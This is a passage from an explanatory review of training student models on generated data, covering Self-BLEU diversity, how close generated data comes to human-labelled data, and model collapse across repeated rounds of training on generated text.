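A student can still learn a simple task from repetitive data. JAPAGEN's generated reviews had a Self-BLEU of 91.7, yet the student trained on them reached 77.8%, compared with 61.6% for one trained on ten human reviews. The S3 film reviews also had a high Self-BLEU and produced a strong student. On most of JAPAGEN's tasks, 5,000 generated examples worked about as well as 50,000, so the cheapest response to repetition may be to generate fewer examples.

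The gap between generated and human data can also be fairly small. Working on customer dialogues, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used generated data to reach 90.7% of the accuracy that human-labelled data gave on a company's own chats, and 93.3% on a public dataset.

Selecting for diversity also isn't always best. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) compares ways of choosing training examples for models that reason about images. On one dataset, choosing by difficulty scored 46.4, while two methods that balanced or restricted topics both scored 45.3. Combining difficulty with a topic restriction scored 44.4. These examples came from an existing pool that may already have been varied, so the result is weak evidence about generators that produce very repetitive examples.

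### Training on generated text again and again

The students described so far each trained on generated data once. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) studied repeated rounds of this training. They trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on human text and used it to generate a new dataset of the same size. They then trained a fresh copy of OPT-350M on only that dataset, used it to generate the next one, and continued until they had six trained models.

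They did this for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories, and measured the variety of words, meaning and sentence structure in the output. Their measures of word variety included 1 minus Self-BLEU. Diversity declined over the rounds, most noticeably on creative tasks. A story can drift further than a summary, which has to follow its article.

When a model is trained on another model's output, rare content disappears first. Suppose one story in 1,000 is about beekeeping. If a model writes 1,000 stories at that rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them is about beekeeping. In that case, a model trained on those stories has no examples of the subject and will probably write about it even less often than the first model did. Common subjects are very unlikely to disappear this way.

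Guo and colleagues replaced all the training data in each round. They acknowledged that real developers would keep the older data too, but cited earlier work suggesting that this would only weaken the effect. Researchers have since disagreed about this. In their review, Zhu, Lin and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that models avoid collapse if each round adds generated text to the human data instead of replacing it. They also cite Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse can occur even when only 1% of the training data is generated.

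The two sides partly use different definitions of model collapse. If collapse means that errors grow without limit from round to round, keeping the human data can prevent it. If it means that a model does worse than it would if trained on the same amount of purely human data, a small share of generated text may be enough to cause it.

In Zhu, Lin and colleagues' own experiments, which used a single round of training, it mattered whether generated data replaced human data or added to it. When they kept the dataset the same size and replaced 10% of the human examples with generated ones, the students got worse on both tasks. When they started with only 2,204 human questions and added generated ones, the students improved, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once about 80% of the data was generated. Less diverse questions helped that model more than highly diverse ones. Adding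 generated stories, which were much further from human writing, made the students worse even though it increased the dataset's diversity.
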